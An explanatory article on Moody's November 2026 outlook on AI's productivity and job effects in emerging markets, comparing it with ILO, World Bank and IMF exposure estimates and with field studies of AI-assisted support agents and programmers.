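# Moody's on AI, productivity and jobs in emerging markets

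## What Moody's said in November 2026

Moody's Ratings is a credit rating agency, which grades governments, banks and companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. Towards the end of each year it publishes outlooks on the conditions it expects borrowers to face in the next one. On 12 November 2026 it reported on emerging markets, broadly the middle-income and fast-developing economies whose governments and companies borrow from international investors. Alongside forecasts of growth and public debt, it said artificial intelligence (AI) could raise productivity, and could also put jobs at risk, in economies that rely heavily on software and outsourced office work. It saw no clear sign of either effect so far, even in India and the Philippines. A rating agency follows such matters because governments repay their debts largely out of taxes, which depend on growth, exports and jobs.

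The work is of two kinds, IT services and business process outsourcing (BPO). IT services means building and maintaining other organisations' software and computer systems, as when a firm in Bangalore keeps a German insurer's claims website running. BPO means paying an outside firm to run a routine operation. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, gives finance and accounting, customer service and payroll as examples. When a traveller rings an airline about a lost suitcase, the person who answers may work for a BPO contractor in Manila. In the Philippines, both are grouped under the name IT-BPM, for information technology and business process management.

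CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) calls the two countries "the world's two outsourcing giants". Around six million Indians work in information technology, according to *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), an Economist article republished in The Straits Times. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that about 1.9 million Filipinos worked in IT and business process management in 2025. The Economist lists software development and payroll among the tasks that AI is best placed to take over from people, so India and the Philippines are the obvious places to look for early effects.

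### The four statements

No open copy of the outlook has turned up on Moody's own website, so its wording comes through newspapers. The fullest account is Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Boost Productivity With Impact on Jobs* (2026) came out about an hour earlier on the same evening, and the opening sentences of the two reports match almost word for word. They probably share a source, perhaps a news agency's copy, so their agreement confirms little. Moody's made four separate statements about AI:

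1. In emerging markets with large software, IT or outsourcing industries, AI could raise productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked.
2. In the same economies, AI could create "displacement risks", the danger that jobs disappear, or never come into being, because AI does the work.
3. Even in India and the Philippines, potentially the most exposed emerging markets, there is "no current clear illustration of either trend".
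4. In most emerging markets, inadequate access to computing capacity (the chips and data centres on which AI runs), digital infrastructure and skills could increasingly determine whether the country captures the gains from AI.

The statements on productivity, displacement and the two countries come from a passage that Daily Pioneer prints as a direct quotation. Both newspapers only paraphrase the statement on computing capacity, infrastructure and skills, using the same words, so its original emphasis is less certain.

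Moody's mentioned productivity and displacement in the same sentence, and the two are linked. If AI lets a support agent close twice as many requests in a shift, the employer gains productivity but also has a reason to hire fewer agents, unless clients send more work. Moody's had already described this link in a January research report, *Six risks that could threaten credit in 2026* (2026), which included a scenario where rapid efficiency gains lead companies to lay off white-collar staff. It used the United States as its example and stressed that the scenario was not its base case (the outcome it expected).

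Moody's wrote of countries' software and outsourcing "exposures", apparently meaning how much of an economy depends on those industries. Economists who study AI and work use the word for the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. A call-centre worker is highly exposed in the economists' sense even in a country that has hardly any call centres and so is hardly exposed in Moody's sense.

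In the statement about India and the Philippines, "either trend" covers productivity as well as jobs, so it gives no more support to people who expect AI to enrich these countries than to people who expect it to cut office jobs there. The statement is also a judgement about how clear the evidence is. A few firms could be getting much more out of each worker, or taking on fewer graduates, without there being a clear national trend.

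A month earlier, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had described a similar situation in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*. Georgieva (2026) saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but also cited IMF research on Asia-Pacific in which employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations. These observations can both be true, and Moody's sentence is compatible with both. In the passage Daily Pioneer quotes, the agency gave no figure for either country and did not explain what would count as a clear illustration.

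The statement on computing capacity, infrastructure and skills applies more widely, to most emerging markets, including the many with little or no outsourcing industry, and it concerns only the gains from AI. Poor networks and scarce skills may well slow job losses at home too, since local firms cannot replace staff with tools they cannot run. But they do not protect jobs at exporters. A call centre in Manila can lose a contract because an American client has adopted AI, whatever the state of Philippine data centres. A country could therefore miss much of the benefit of AI and still lose some jobs to it. Moody's, as reported, neither says this will happen nor rules it out.

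### What the newspapers changed

Moody's wrote "could", and both newspapers kept the word in their opening sentences. In their headlines, though, Daily Pioneer wrote that AI "can bring productivity gains" and Deccan Chronicle that it "can boost productivity". The change is small, but it makes a possibility sound more like an established ability.

More importantly, both opening sentences say AI could end up "displacing jobs", whereas Moody's said it could create displacement risks. Moody's hedged twice, saying that AI *could* create a *risk*. The quoted passage also doesn't contain the word "jobs", although it is hard to see what else Moody's had in mind.

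Daily Pioneer's headline also describes the impact on India as "not yet clearly visible". The word "yet" suggests that an effect is coming, which "no current clear illustration" does not. The headline and opening sentence also omit the Philippines, as one might expect in an Indian newspaper. A reader who stopped there would conclude that AI brings gains and job losses and that India will eventually see both, which is much more than Moody's claimed.

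### Ratings, outlooks and the other Moody's

In the legal notice at the end of its January report, Moody's defines credit risk as the risk that a borrower may not meet its contractual financial obligations as they come due, together with the estimated loss if it defaults. According to the notice, a credit rating is Moody's current opinion of that risk relative to other borrowers and does not cover any other risk, such as swings in a bond's market price.

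Moody's expresses the opinion in letters and numbers, from Aaa (highest) to C (lowest). The Philippines has a Baa2 rating. According to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, this indicates moderate credit risk and is one notch above the minimum for "investment grade", the upper part of the scale, which many cautious investors require.

In credit ratings, "outlook" has two meanings. A rating's outlook indicates which way the rating may move. According to GMA Network, a stable outlook means that a change is unlikely over the medium term. Inquirer's *Moody's affirms Philippines' Baa2 rating* (2026) reported that Moody's affirmed the country's Baa2 rating with a stable outlook on 24 August 2026. That was a rating action, a formal decision about one borrower. The document of 12 November is an outlook in the other sense, a survey of conditions across many countries, and it changes no rating. On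 the page that carries *Global Macro 2026* (2025), Moody's describes these yearly surveys as a view of "the key forces shaping credit markets worldwide".

In June 2026 Moody's affirmed Malaysia's rating at A3 with a stable outlook, as Xinhua's *Moody's affirms Malaysia at A3 stable on AI-related growth* (2026) correctly reported. Malaysiakini's *Moody's lifts Malaysia's outlook to A3 stable on AI-related growth* (2026) confused the rating with the outlook and reported a rise that had not happened. Malaysia was already at A3 with a stable outlook in Moody's emerging-markets survey of November 2025, which Wealth and Society's *Domestic shifts and geopolitics shape emerging market stability in 2026* (2025) reproduces.

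Moody's Analytics causes a different confusion. It belongs to the same corporate group, but it forecasts the economy and issues no credit ratings. In July 2026 it forecast that the world economy would grow by 2.5 percent in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2027, with the AI boom helping some countries but not others. Daily Pioneer's *AI fuels ‘K’-shaped global economy, says Moody’s* (2026) named Moody's Analytics in the text but only "Moody's" in the headline.

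Moody's Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026), a presentation from February, set out economic scenarios with a probability for each. In the baseline, which has a 45 percent probability, new jobs more than make up for those that AI removes. The presentation's productivity chart uses American data. Moody's Ratings gave no probability in the remarks about India and the Philippines that the press has quoted, and the 45 percent from Moody's Analytics does not apply to them.

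Moody's also published other outlooks that week, which treated AI mainly as an investment. On 9 November it predicted weaker credit conditions worldwide in 2027 and said technology companies would have to show that their spending on AI pays off, according to ABC Color's *Moody’s anticipa presiones crediticias y una prueba de rentabilidad para la IA* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Credit Conditions Across The World May Weaken In 2027* (2026) reported the same concern about whether revenues and productivity gains justify the amount spent. A separate outlook for governments, which Daily Pioneer quotes, listed disappointing returns on AI investment among the risks to the world economy. Such disappointing returns could hurt an emerging market even if it had used little AI itself.

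### Which countries count as emerging

Moody's uses the term "emerging markets" broadly. Its 2025 survey refers to more than 100 emerging-market governments, including Poland, Chile and Saudi Arabia, which the World Bank classes as high-income, as well as Ethiopia and Uganda, which are far poorer.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on the promise of AI, examines AI's effects on the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). These are all the countries whose average income per person is below the World Bank's high-income line.

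"Developing economies" is a looser term, with no agreed list of countries. EconoTimes uses it for the World Bank's income group, and Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, uses "developing countries" in much the same way. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, contrasts advanced economies with emerging market economies. IFC, the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, uses "emerging markets and developing economies" in *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, but switches to income groups when it compares building costs.

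So figures from different institutions are not strictly comparable, even when newspapers give them the same label. Roy reports a World Bank comparison in which the share of jobs that generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or speech on request) could automate is over three times as large in high-income countries as in low- and middle-income ones. With a gap that wide, it matters which group a country like Poland is in. India and the Philippines are emerging markets on Moody's list and middle-income countries on the World Bank's, so this problem doesn't affect what Moody's said about them. It does affect the statement about "most emerging markets", which a World Bank average can support or undermine only roughly.

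### The outlook of a year earlier

Moody's also discussed AI in its previous emerging-markets outlook. On 17 November 2025, it said AI and data centres offered strong opportunities for growth, especially to early adopters, but also carried "execution, cyber and social risks", according to Bernama's *Emerging Market Macroeconomic, Credit Condition to Remain Resilient in 2026* (2025). According to the longer text in Wealth and Society, the social risk is that technology, particularly AI, might replace jobs, including at call centres.

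Moody's did not expect this to happen soon. It wrote that AI was likely to support employees rather than fully replace them for the next two to three years. It observed that companies were training their staff for AI-led services, which helped to limit job losses, and it found "limited evidence" that AI had disrupted the earnings of large call-centre companies. It worried that firms with less money, including some IT outsourcing companies, might be unable to keep up the investment needed to compete. Moody's had been blunter five days earlier in its global forecast, *Global Macro 2026*, where it wrote that rapid technological advances offer productivity gains "even as they render certain sectors and occupations obsolete".

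Much of the 2026 position was therefore already in place in 2025, but the relevant evidence has changed. In 2025 Moody's looked at company earnings and named no country in its remarks on call-centre jobs. Earnings are a poor guide to employment, since a call-centre company can protect its profits by cutting staff. In 2026 the agency discussed whole countries, named the two where effects should show first, and extended its verdict to productivity. It was also more confident about the benefits in 2025, when it wrote that early adopters "will benefit". In 2026 it wrote only that outsourcing economies "could" benefit, though the two groups are not the same.

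Moody's view of what countries need to gain from AI has changed mostly in emphasis. The 2025 outlook predicted that technology would widen the gaps between emerging markets and advanced economies, and among emerging markets themselves. It found weaknesses in talent, infrastructure and regulation even in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were investing heavily. By June 2026, in the report on Malaysia that Xinhua covered, Moody's expected most of the benefit to go to economies with the infrastructure, skilled workers and institutions to adopt AI. The November statement focuses on countries that lack these, and adds computing capacity to the list.

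Some countries can also gain by supplying AI instead of using it. The 2025 outlook named Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as places where foreign operators would build data centres, and Xinhua attributes Malaysia's affirmed rating to its exports of AI-related goods. This income can arrive long before local offices and factories become more productive.

Moody's had predicted that AI would mostly support workers for two to three years, a period that ends between late 2027 and late 2028. The lack of clear displacement in November 2026 fits that prediction, but it doesn't show what will happen after the period ends.

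## Which jobs are exposed to AI

Moody's wrote about the exposure of whole countries, but economists usually measure the exposure of individual jobs, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. These measures describe what is technically possible and are not forecasts. A highly exposed job can last for years if employers don't buy the software, or if AI makes the service cheaper and that brings in more customers.

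### From tasks to a national figure

To measure exposure, researchers split an occupation into tasks, score each task by how much of it AI could do, average the scores, and count how many people hold the job.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has a global index of this kind. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) scored tasks from 0 to 1 for its latest version, in *Generative AI and Jobs*. A score of 0 means that generative AI cannot perform the task, and 1 means that it can perform it entirely, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

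The team based the scores on a survey of 1,640 people working in Poland, where the official job classification lists nearly 30,000 tasks. Respondents rated tasks from their own broad line of work, producing 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed a large sample, and the team then used AI models to reconcile the workers' and experts' scores and extend them to the tasks in the international classification of occupations. The scores therefore depend partly on AI output, though the team checked by hand the tasks whose scores had changed most since the 2023 version.

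The table below works through the method for an agent who answers calls from an airline's passengers. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Task | Score | Share of shift, general enquiries | Share of shift, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the booking and read its history | 0.8 | 15% | 10% |
| Answer routine questions about fares and baggage | 0.7 | 40% | 15% |
| Write up the call | 0.8 | 15% | 10% |
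| Calm an angry passenger | 0.3 | 10% | 25% |
| Decide on compensation outside the standard rules | 0.3 | 10% | 25% |
| Chase an airport about a missing suitcase | 0.4 | 10% | 15% |
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The 0.55 average counts every task equally. The ILO index does the same, because job classifications don't show how often people perform each task or how much it matters. Weighting the same six scores by the time each task takes gives 0.62 for an agent on general enquiries and 0.48 for one on the complaints desk. A single score for an occupation can hide such differences between workers.

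Suppose 500,000 of a country's 50 million workers, or 1 percent, have this job. In the last step, researchers choose a cut-off score and add up the employment shares of all the occupations above it to get the national figure. Each occupation counts as a whole, so either all 500,000 agents count as exposed or none do, whichever desk they work on.

### Automation or augmentation

The airline could keep the agent answering calls and use AI to find bookings, suggest answers and write up the calls. This is augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do a task faster or better. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a call-centre worker in the Philippines whose AI tool listens to her conversations with an American bank's customers and suggests replies. Some suggestions save her time, and she discards others.

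The airline could instead let AI answer every routine call and keep a few agents for complaints and missing suitcases. This is automation, where AI does the task in place of a worker. The six scores are compatible with either choice, which depends largely on how much a wrong answer costs the airline and whether passengers will put up with talking to a machine.

To count how many jobs lean towards automation and how many towards augmentation, the ILO uses both the average of each job's task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from that average. If nearly all of a job's tasks score high, little is left for a person to do, so the job leans towards automation. If some score high and others low, employers still need the person, so the job leans towards augmentation.

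Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues sort exposed occupations into four groups. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) combines these into two. A job leans towards automation if its average exposure score is 0.5 or more, and towards augmentation if its average is lower but the average plus the spread reaches 0.5. All other jobs count as minimally exposed or not exposed.

The next table gives the scores that Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues published for some jobs that matter to outsourcing, with a market trader for comparison.

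| Occupation | Average score | Spread | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 | Automation |
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 | Automation |
| Payroll clerks | 0.61 | 0.08 | Automation |
| Contact centre salespersons | 0.61 | 0.10 | Automation |
| Contact centre information clerks | 0.58 | 0.06 | Automation |
| Applications programmers | 0.57 | 0.08 | Automation |
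| Software developers | 0.53 | 0.07 | Automation |
| Accountants | 0.51 | 0.08 | Automation |
| Systems analysts | 0.49 | 0.05 | Augmentation |
| Stall and market salespersons | 0.35 | 0.17 | Augmentation |

Clerical jobs have the highest scores, which is partly why women are more exposed than men. Worldwide, 4.7 percent of employed women and 2.4 percent of employed men work in the most exposed of the four groups.

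Nearly all the services the outsourcing industry offers fall on the automation side. But the rule is crude near the cutoff, where the scores of accountants and systems analysts differ by only 0.02. The hypothetical airline agent, with an average of 0.55, would count as leaning towards automation even though half of the agent's tasks score 0.4 or less. The same agent would fall on the other side if assigned to the complaints desk.

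Jobs that AI augments can still be at risk. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues point out that automating even some of a job's tasks can reduce the number of workers an employer needs.

### The World Bank's estimates

The World Bank (2026) said when it released the World Development Report on 4 August that generative AI put 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It also estimated that AI could make workers markedly more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in high-income countries.

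The two groups of countries therefore differ much more in risk than in benefit. The gap in risk comes mostly from the mix of occupations, as rich countries employ far more clerks and office professionals. Jobs that AI could assist, such as shop assistant, manager and driver, are common everywhere.

The percentages describe current jobs and don't predict how many will disappear. The World Bank's wording varies in strength. It refers to jobs "at risk" in its announcement and jobs "amenable to automation" in the report's overview. Its mildest wording is in an overview chart covering 137 countries, which labels the two categories high and medium exposure. According to the chart's note, high exposure is more likely to lead to automation and medium exposure to AI complementing the worker.

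The World Bank's estimates also rely on the ILO's 2025 task scores, so when the two institutions agree about which jobs are exposed, it is largely because they use the same scores. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler's paper as the source of the exposure data, and that paper uses the ILO scores.

### How far the indices agree

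In a box on measurement, the World Bank compares the ILO index with two other commonly used indexes. Felten and colleagues measure how much the abilities a job requires overlap with ten applications of AI. Eloundou and colleagues had people and an AI model judge whether a language model could do a task as well as a person in less than half the time.

These methods rank occupations in much the same order. The World Bank compared six versions of the three indices and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest figure involves a version built around image recognition, which has little to do with most office work.

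All three indices combine a standard description of each job with somebody's judgement of what AI can do, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The World Bank warns that such measures involve subjective judgement, use fixed descriptions of today's tasks, ignore obstacles to adoption and miss any new tasks that AI creates.

Similar rankings can also produce very different totals, since each team uses its own cutoff for which jobs count as exposed. The World Bank's two categories together cover 20.7 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 32.9 percent in high-income ones. The 2025 ILO estimates are close to that, at 11 percent in low-income countries, 20 percent in lower-middle-income, 25 percent in upper-middle-income and 34 percent in high-income ones.

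The IMF's index, which Cazzaniga and colleagues published in January 2024, puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 26 percent in low-income countries, 40 percent in emerging markets and 60 percent in advanced economies. It builds on Felten and colleagues' approach and covers AI in general, whereas the ILO index covers only generative AI. Credible sources can therefore be found both for the claim that AI affects a fifth of jobs in the developing world and for the claim that it affects two-fifths of jobs in emerging markets. All of these indices show exposure rising with national income.

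Another difficulty is that people with the same job title do different work in different countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler examined skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries perform substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. They conclude that standard indices overstate generative AI's likely influence in poorer countries.

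The direction of this finding is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Some of the surveys date from 2012, and most of the task measures for the developing countries had to be estimated from people's answers about using a computer at work. The correction probably applies less to exporters. For example, a support agent in Manila who follows an American client's procedures on the client's software does much the same work as an agent in Ohio.

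### Few exposed jobs, one exposed industry

Moody's warning about displacement can be right even if only 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries lean towards automation. That percentage is a share of all workers, including farmers, builders and street traders, so it can be low even when an important industry is heavily exposed. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 2 million of them in outsourcing, and every outsourcing job leans towards automation. Outsourcing would add just two percentage points to the national figure, even though the country could depend on it for a large part of its export income.

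India has roughly six million IT workers in a population of more than 1.4 billion, so even a severe shock to them would barely change a national average. According to the World Bank, highly exposed services such as IT, finance and professional work provided only 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its growth between 2006 and 2019.

The exposed jobs also tend to be among the better ones. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that 32.5 percent of college graduates in low-income countries work in exposed occupations, not far below the 37.7 percent in high-income countries. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. The researchers worry that office work, which gave many people in today's rich countries a way into secure employment, could shrink in poorer countries before it has grown.

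UN News (2025) similarly concluded from the ILO's research that lower exposure does not mean lower risk. Even a little automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where labour protections are weak or few people have digital access. The World Bank reports low national percentages, but it also says that countries relying on outsourced call centres and back offices face growing pressure.

Moody's and the World Bank can therefore both be right. Moody's statement about India and the Philippines is about particular industries, so the 4.5 percent is the wrong number for judging it. The World Bank's estimates are more useful for judging Moody's statement about most emerging markets, where the jobs that AI could improve outnumber those it could automate by more than three to one. However, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that the workers who stand to gain are the ones more likely to lack internet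 access.

### Hard cases

Some jobs consist of tasks that AI could do, but the law or the employer holds a person responsible for the result. Credit and loans officers score 0.60 on the ILO index, with a spread of only 0.04, which puts them in the most exposed group. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues say banks might hesitate to hand mortgage approvals over to AI because they want human judgement and accountability. The score doesn't reflect such hesitation because it measures only whether AI could do the work. The IMF tries to allow for it in its index by considering, among other things, how serious the consequences of an error would be.

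Requiring a person to take responsibility for decisions protects an occupation better than it protects the number of people employed in it. If a human must approve each loan but AI prepares the files, one officer may be able to check and sign as many as three did before. Outsourced workers may not have this protection. A contractor's employee in Manila who assembles the file has highly exposed tasks, while the person who answers for the decision may work for the client overseas.

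An informal trader with a phone is hard to classify. Stall and market salespersons average 0.35 on the ILO index, well below software developers, but their task scores vary enough that the average plus the spread is 0.52, just high enough to count as exposed to augmentation. If the scores were slightly more uniform, the whole occupation would drop out of the World Bank's 16.2 percent. This matters in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of workers are self-employed, many of them in retail.

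The score also assumes that the trader's work resembles the standard description. A woman who sells tomatoes from a stall and keeps her accounts in her head may have little use for a tool that drafts messages or tracks stock, even if her phone can run it. No employer can replace her with AI, so calling her "exposed" means only that she might benefit from it, even though the same word also describes a payroll clerk, whom an employer could replace.

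The most serious problem with these estimates is their age. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues describe them as a static snapshot from the start of 2025. Since then, AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, have become able to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. An index that scores tasks one at a time can miss this change, because joining the tasks together was part of what protected programmers. The score of 0.53 for software developers is almost certainly too low now.

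Newer scores are sometimes lower. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions of the ILO index, the scores of web developers and database specialists rose, while those of many clerks fell. The 2023 version gave some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, scores as high as 0.9, but two years of experience showed that these tasks still took considerable human effort.

The World Bank's national percentages change only when an occupation's score crosses a threshold. Raising the developers' score would not change them, because developers already count as leaning towards automation. Systems analysts score 0.49, so a rise of 0.01 would move them into that group.

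Many more jobs would be exposed if AI could do manual work. The World Bank modelled a scenario in which AI can do routine physical tasks, including many in farming and manufacturing. More than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would then be exposed by 2035, compared with about a quarter if AI advances more moderately.

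## How AI raises productivity, and by how much

Exposure shows which work AI could change. Whether a country becomes richer as a result depends on labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Economists usually measure output as value added, which is the value of what firms sell minus the cost of the materials and services they buy from others. If an hour of call-centre work adds $10 of value this year and $11 next year, after adjusting for inflation, labour productivity has risen by 10 percent.

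Output can grow without any change in productivity, for example when a company hires 10 percent more agents and answers 10 percent more calls. Profit can also rise without a change in productivity, if a company cuts wages or raises prices while its agents work as before. Saving time on a task doesn't raise productivity until somebody puts the time to use.

### From one task to a whole company

The airline agent on general enquiries spends 15 percent of each shift writing up calls, or 72 minutes of an eight-hour day. The table shows how the shift would change if AI halved that time, again using invented numbers.

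| What happens | Minutes still saved |
|---|---|
| AI halves the time spent writing up calls | 36 |
| The agent checks the AI's notes | 24 |
| The agent corrects mistakes that turn up later | 20 |
| For part of the remaining time, no caller is waiting | 15 |

With 15 more minutes for calls, the agent can handle about 3 percent more of them. If only half of the airline's agents use the tool, the airline can handle about 1.5 percent more calls overall. The software company could still truthfully advertise that its product makes the task twice as fast.

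Employers can recover some of these losses, for instance by changing shifts so that agents wait less. Other losses appear only at the national level. Many firms adopt AI late or not at all, and a firm that uses it to win customers from a local rival gains more than the country does. If employers need fewer hours of work, the national gain also depends on whether the workers find other productive jobs.

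Published estimates of AI's productivity gains are smaller at larger scales. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full text of this year's World Development Report, reports gains of about 6 to 88 percent in a survey of research on single tasks. The 88 percent figure comes from asking programmers how much more productive they felt. Among 12,000 European firms, AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. Answers from 750 American finance chiefs imply a gain of 0.8 percentage points in 2025 in finance and high-skill services. These studies cover different tools, years and kinds of work, so lost time can't explain the whole difference.

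### Support agents in the Philippines

The most direct evidence that AI can raise productivity in an outsourcing economy comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large American software company, either directly or through outsourcing firms. Most worked from offices in the Philippines, and 89 percent were outside the United States. They all did much the same job, using text chat to answer technical questions from small-business owners in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes.

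The AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, marking which ones had gone well and which agents were top performers. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of licences. As a result, at any time during the rollout, some agents had the tool while others doing the same job did not. The tool was used by 1,636 agents, in 1.2 million of the 3 million chats studied.

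A simple comparison between users and non-users would have been misleading, because the agents who received the tool were already better at the job. They had been resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's results before and after, and used agents without the tool to estimate what would have happened anyway. In simplified form, their equation is:

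*problems resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × AI access + error*

AI access is 0 before an agent receives the tool and 1 afterwards, so β is the effect of the tool. The estimated effect was 0.30 more problems resolved per hour, a gain of 15.2 percent over the starting average of 1.97. Without the adjustment for differences between agents and in their experience, the estimate would have been 23.9 percent.

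Agents finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. On average, they did not work faster by giving worse help, since the share of problems they solved did not change by a statistically significant amount and customer satisfaction did not change meaningfully.

Gains varied widely among agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from their own methods and may have found the suggestions distracting.

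Some of the benefit seems to have come from agents learning. When the software failed and made no suggestions, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it. The tool also improved agents' written English, especially for those who started with the weakest skills. That matters in a business where firms in Manila compete for American customers.

Managers chose who received the tool first, although the World Bank's survey of research lists this study as a randomised trial. In a small randomised pilot, the 22 agents who received the tool improved by similar amounts. Slightly different figures circulate because Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 percent, and 34 percent for novices, in a 2023 working paper covering 5,179 agents.

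The 15.2 percent estimate covers only some of the agents, because outsourcing firms did not consistently record whether agents had solved the customer's problem. This makes the evidence on those firms a little weaker. The number of chats handled per hour, which is available for all agents, also rose by about 15 percent.

The result comes from one company and from AI that predates ChatGPT. Newer tools could well help agents more, but they can also handle whole conversations themselves, which this study did not test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on the company's overall demand for labour, so they could not show who received the gain or whether it led to job losses.

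### Programmers

Results have varied more in software development, the other large outsourced trade. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained most, as in customer support. In a separate analysis, access to the assistant increased the number of code changes submitted each week by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft, but by only 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture, which sells IT services and outsourcing.

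AI slowed experienced software developers down in one well-known experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20 percent faster.

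We can learn little about today's AI from the slowdown, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

METR, the research organisation that ran this experiment, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Developers from the original study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

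Both estimates are probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. The lower pay also discouraged some people from joining.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the effect is that large. Its own staff, who know how badly people can misjudge it, gave the lowest estimates of any group METR examined.

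The best longer-term evidence comes from one software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in approved code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with practice. By the tenth month, the company had nearly doubled its output per engineer.

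The additional code still needed review. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, automated tools took over much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair code more often, so quality did not visibly decline during the study. But the number of code changes does not measure value added, and developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

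He and his colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not restrict its use. The gains were also concentrated in newer code, with almost none in old code. IT-services firms often maintain systems their clients have used for many years, and may gain much less from AI on that work.

### Small firms and other developing countries

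Almost 90 percent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the World Bank. Few of them have jobs like those of Philippine support agents or professional programmers.

In Kenya, Otis and colleagues tested an AI adviser for small business owners. Businesses that had been doing well improved, but those that had been doing badly got worse. Owners with weaker business skills were more likely to follow generic advice, even when it didn't suit their business. Owners with stronger skills questioned the adviser until they got more specific advice, and then applied it more successfully.

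This reverses the pattern in the customer-support study, where the weakest workers gained most, probably because the Kenyan owners had to use more judgement. The support tool offered replies based on how the best agents had done the same job, while the Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves whether a suggestion made sense for their shop.

An experiment with start-ups in middle- and high-income countries had a more encouraging result. Kim and colleagues told some firms in a business-support programme how other firms had used AI successfully. The firms given this information adopted AI 44 percent more, and their revenues almost doubled. But higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher productivity, and start-ups in such a programme are not typical small businesses.

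*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the large Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents. Other studies cited by the World Bank found that AI raised productivity at Chinese firms, especially at large firms and those that were already more productive.

In developing countries, AI has helped weak workers inside a well-organised company, and it has helped strong firms more than weak ones. Outsourcing companies are better placed to benefit than most local businesses because they have standard procedures, managers and detailed records of their staff's work.

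### From an industry to GDP

When particular kinds of work become more productive, gross domestic product (GDP), the total value added in a country, rises. The gain is roughly the share of GDP that the affected work accounts for, multiplied by the proportion saved on that work. This rule rests on Hulten's theorem, and the economist Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024 to estimate the effects of AI.

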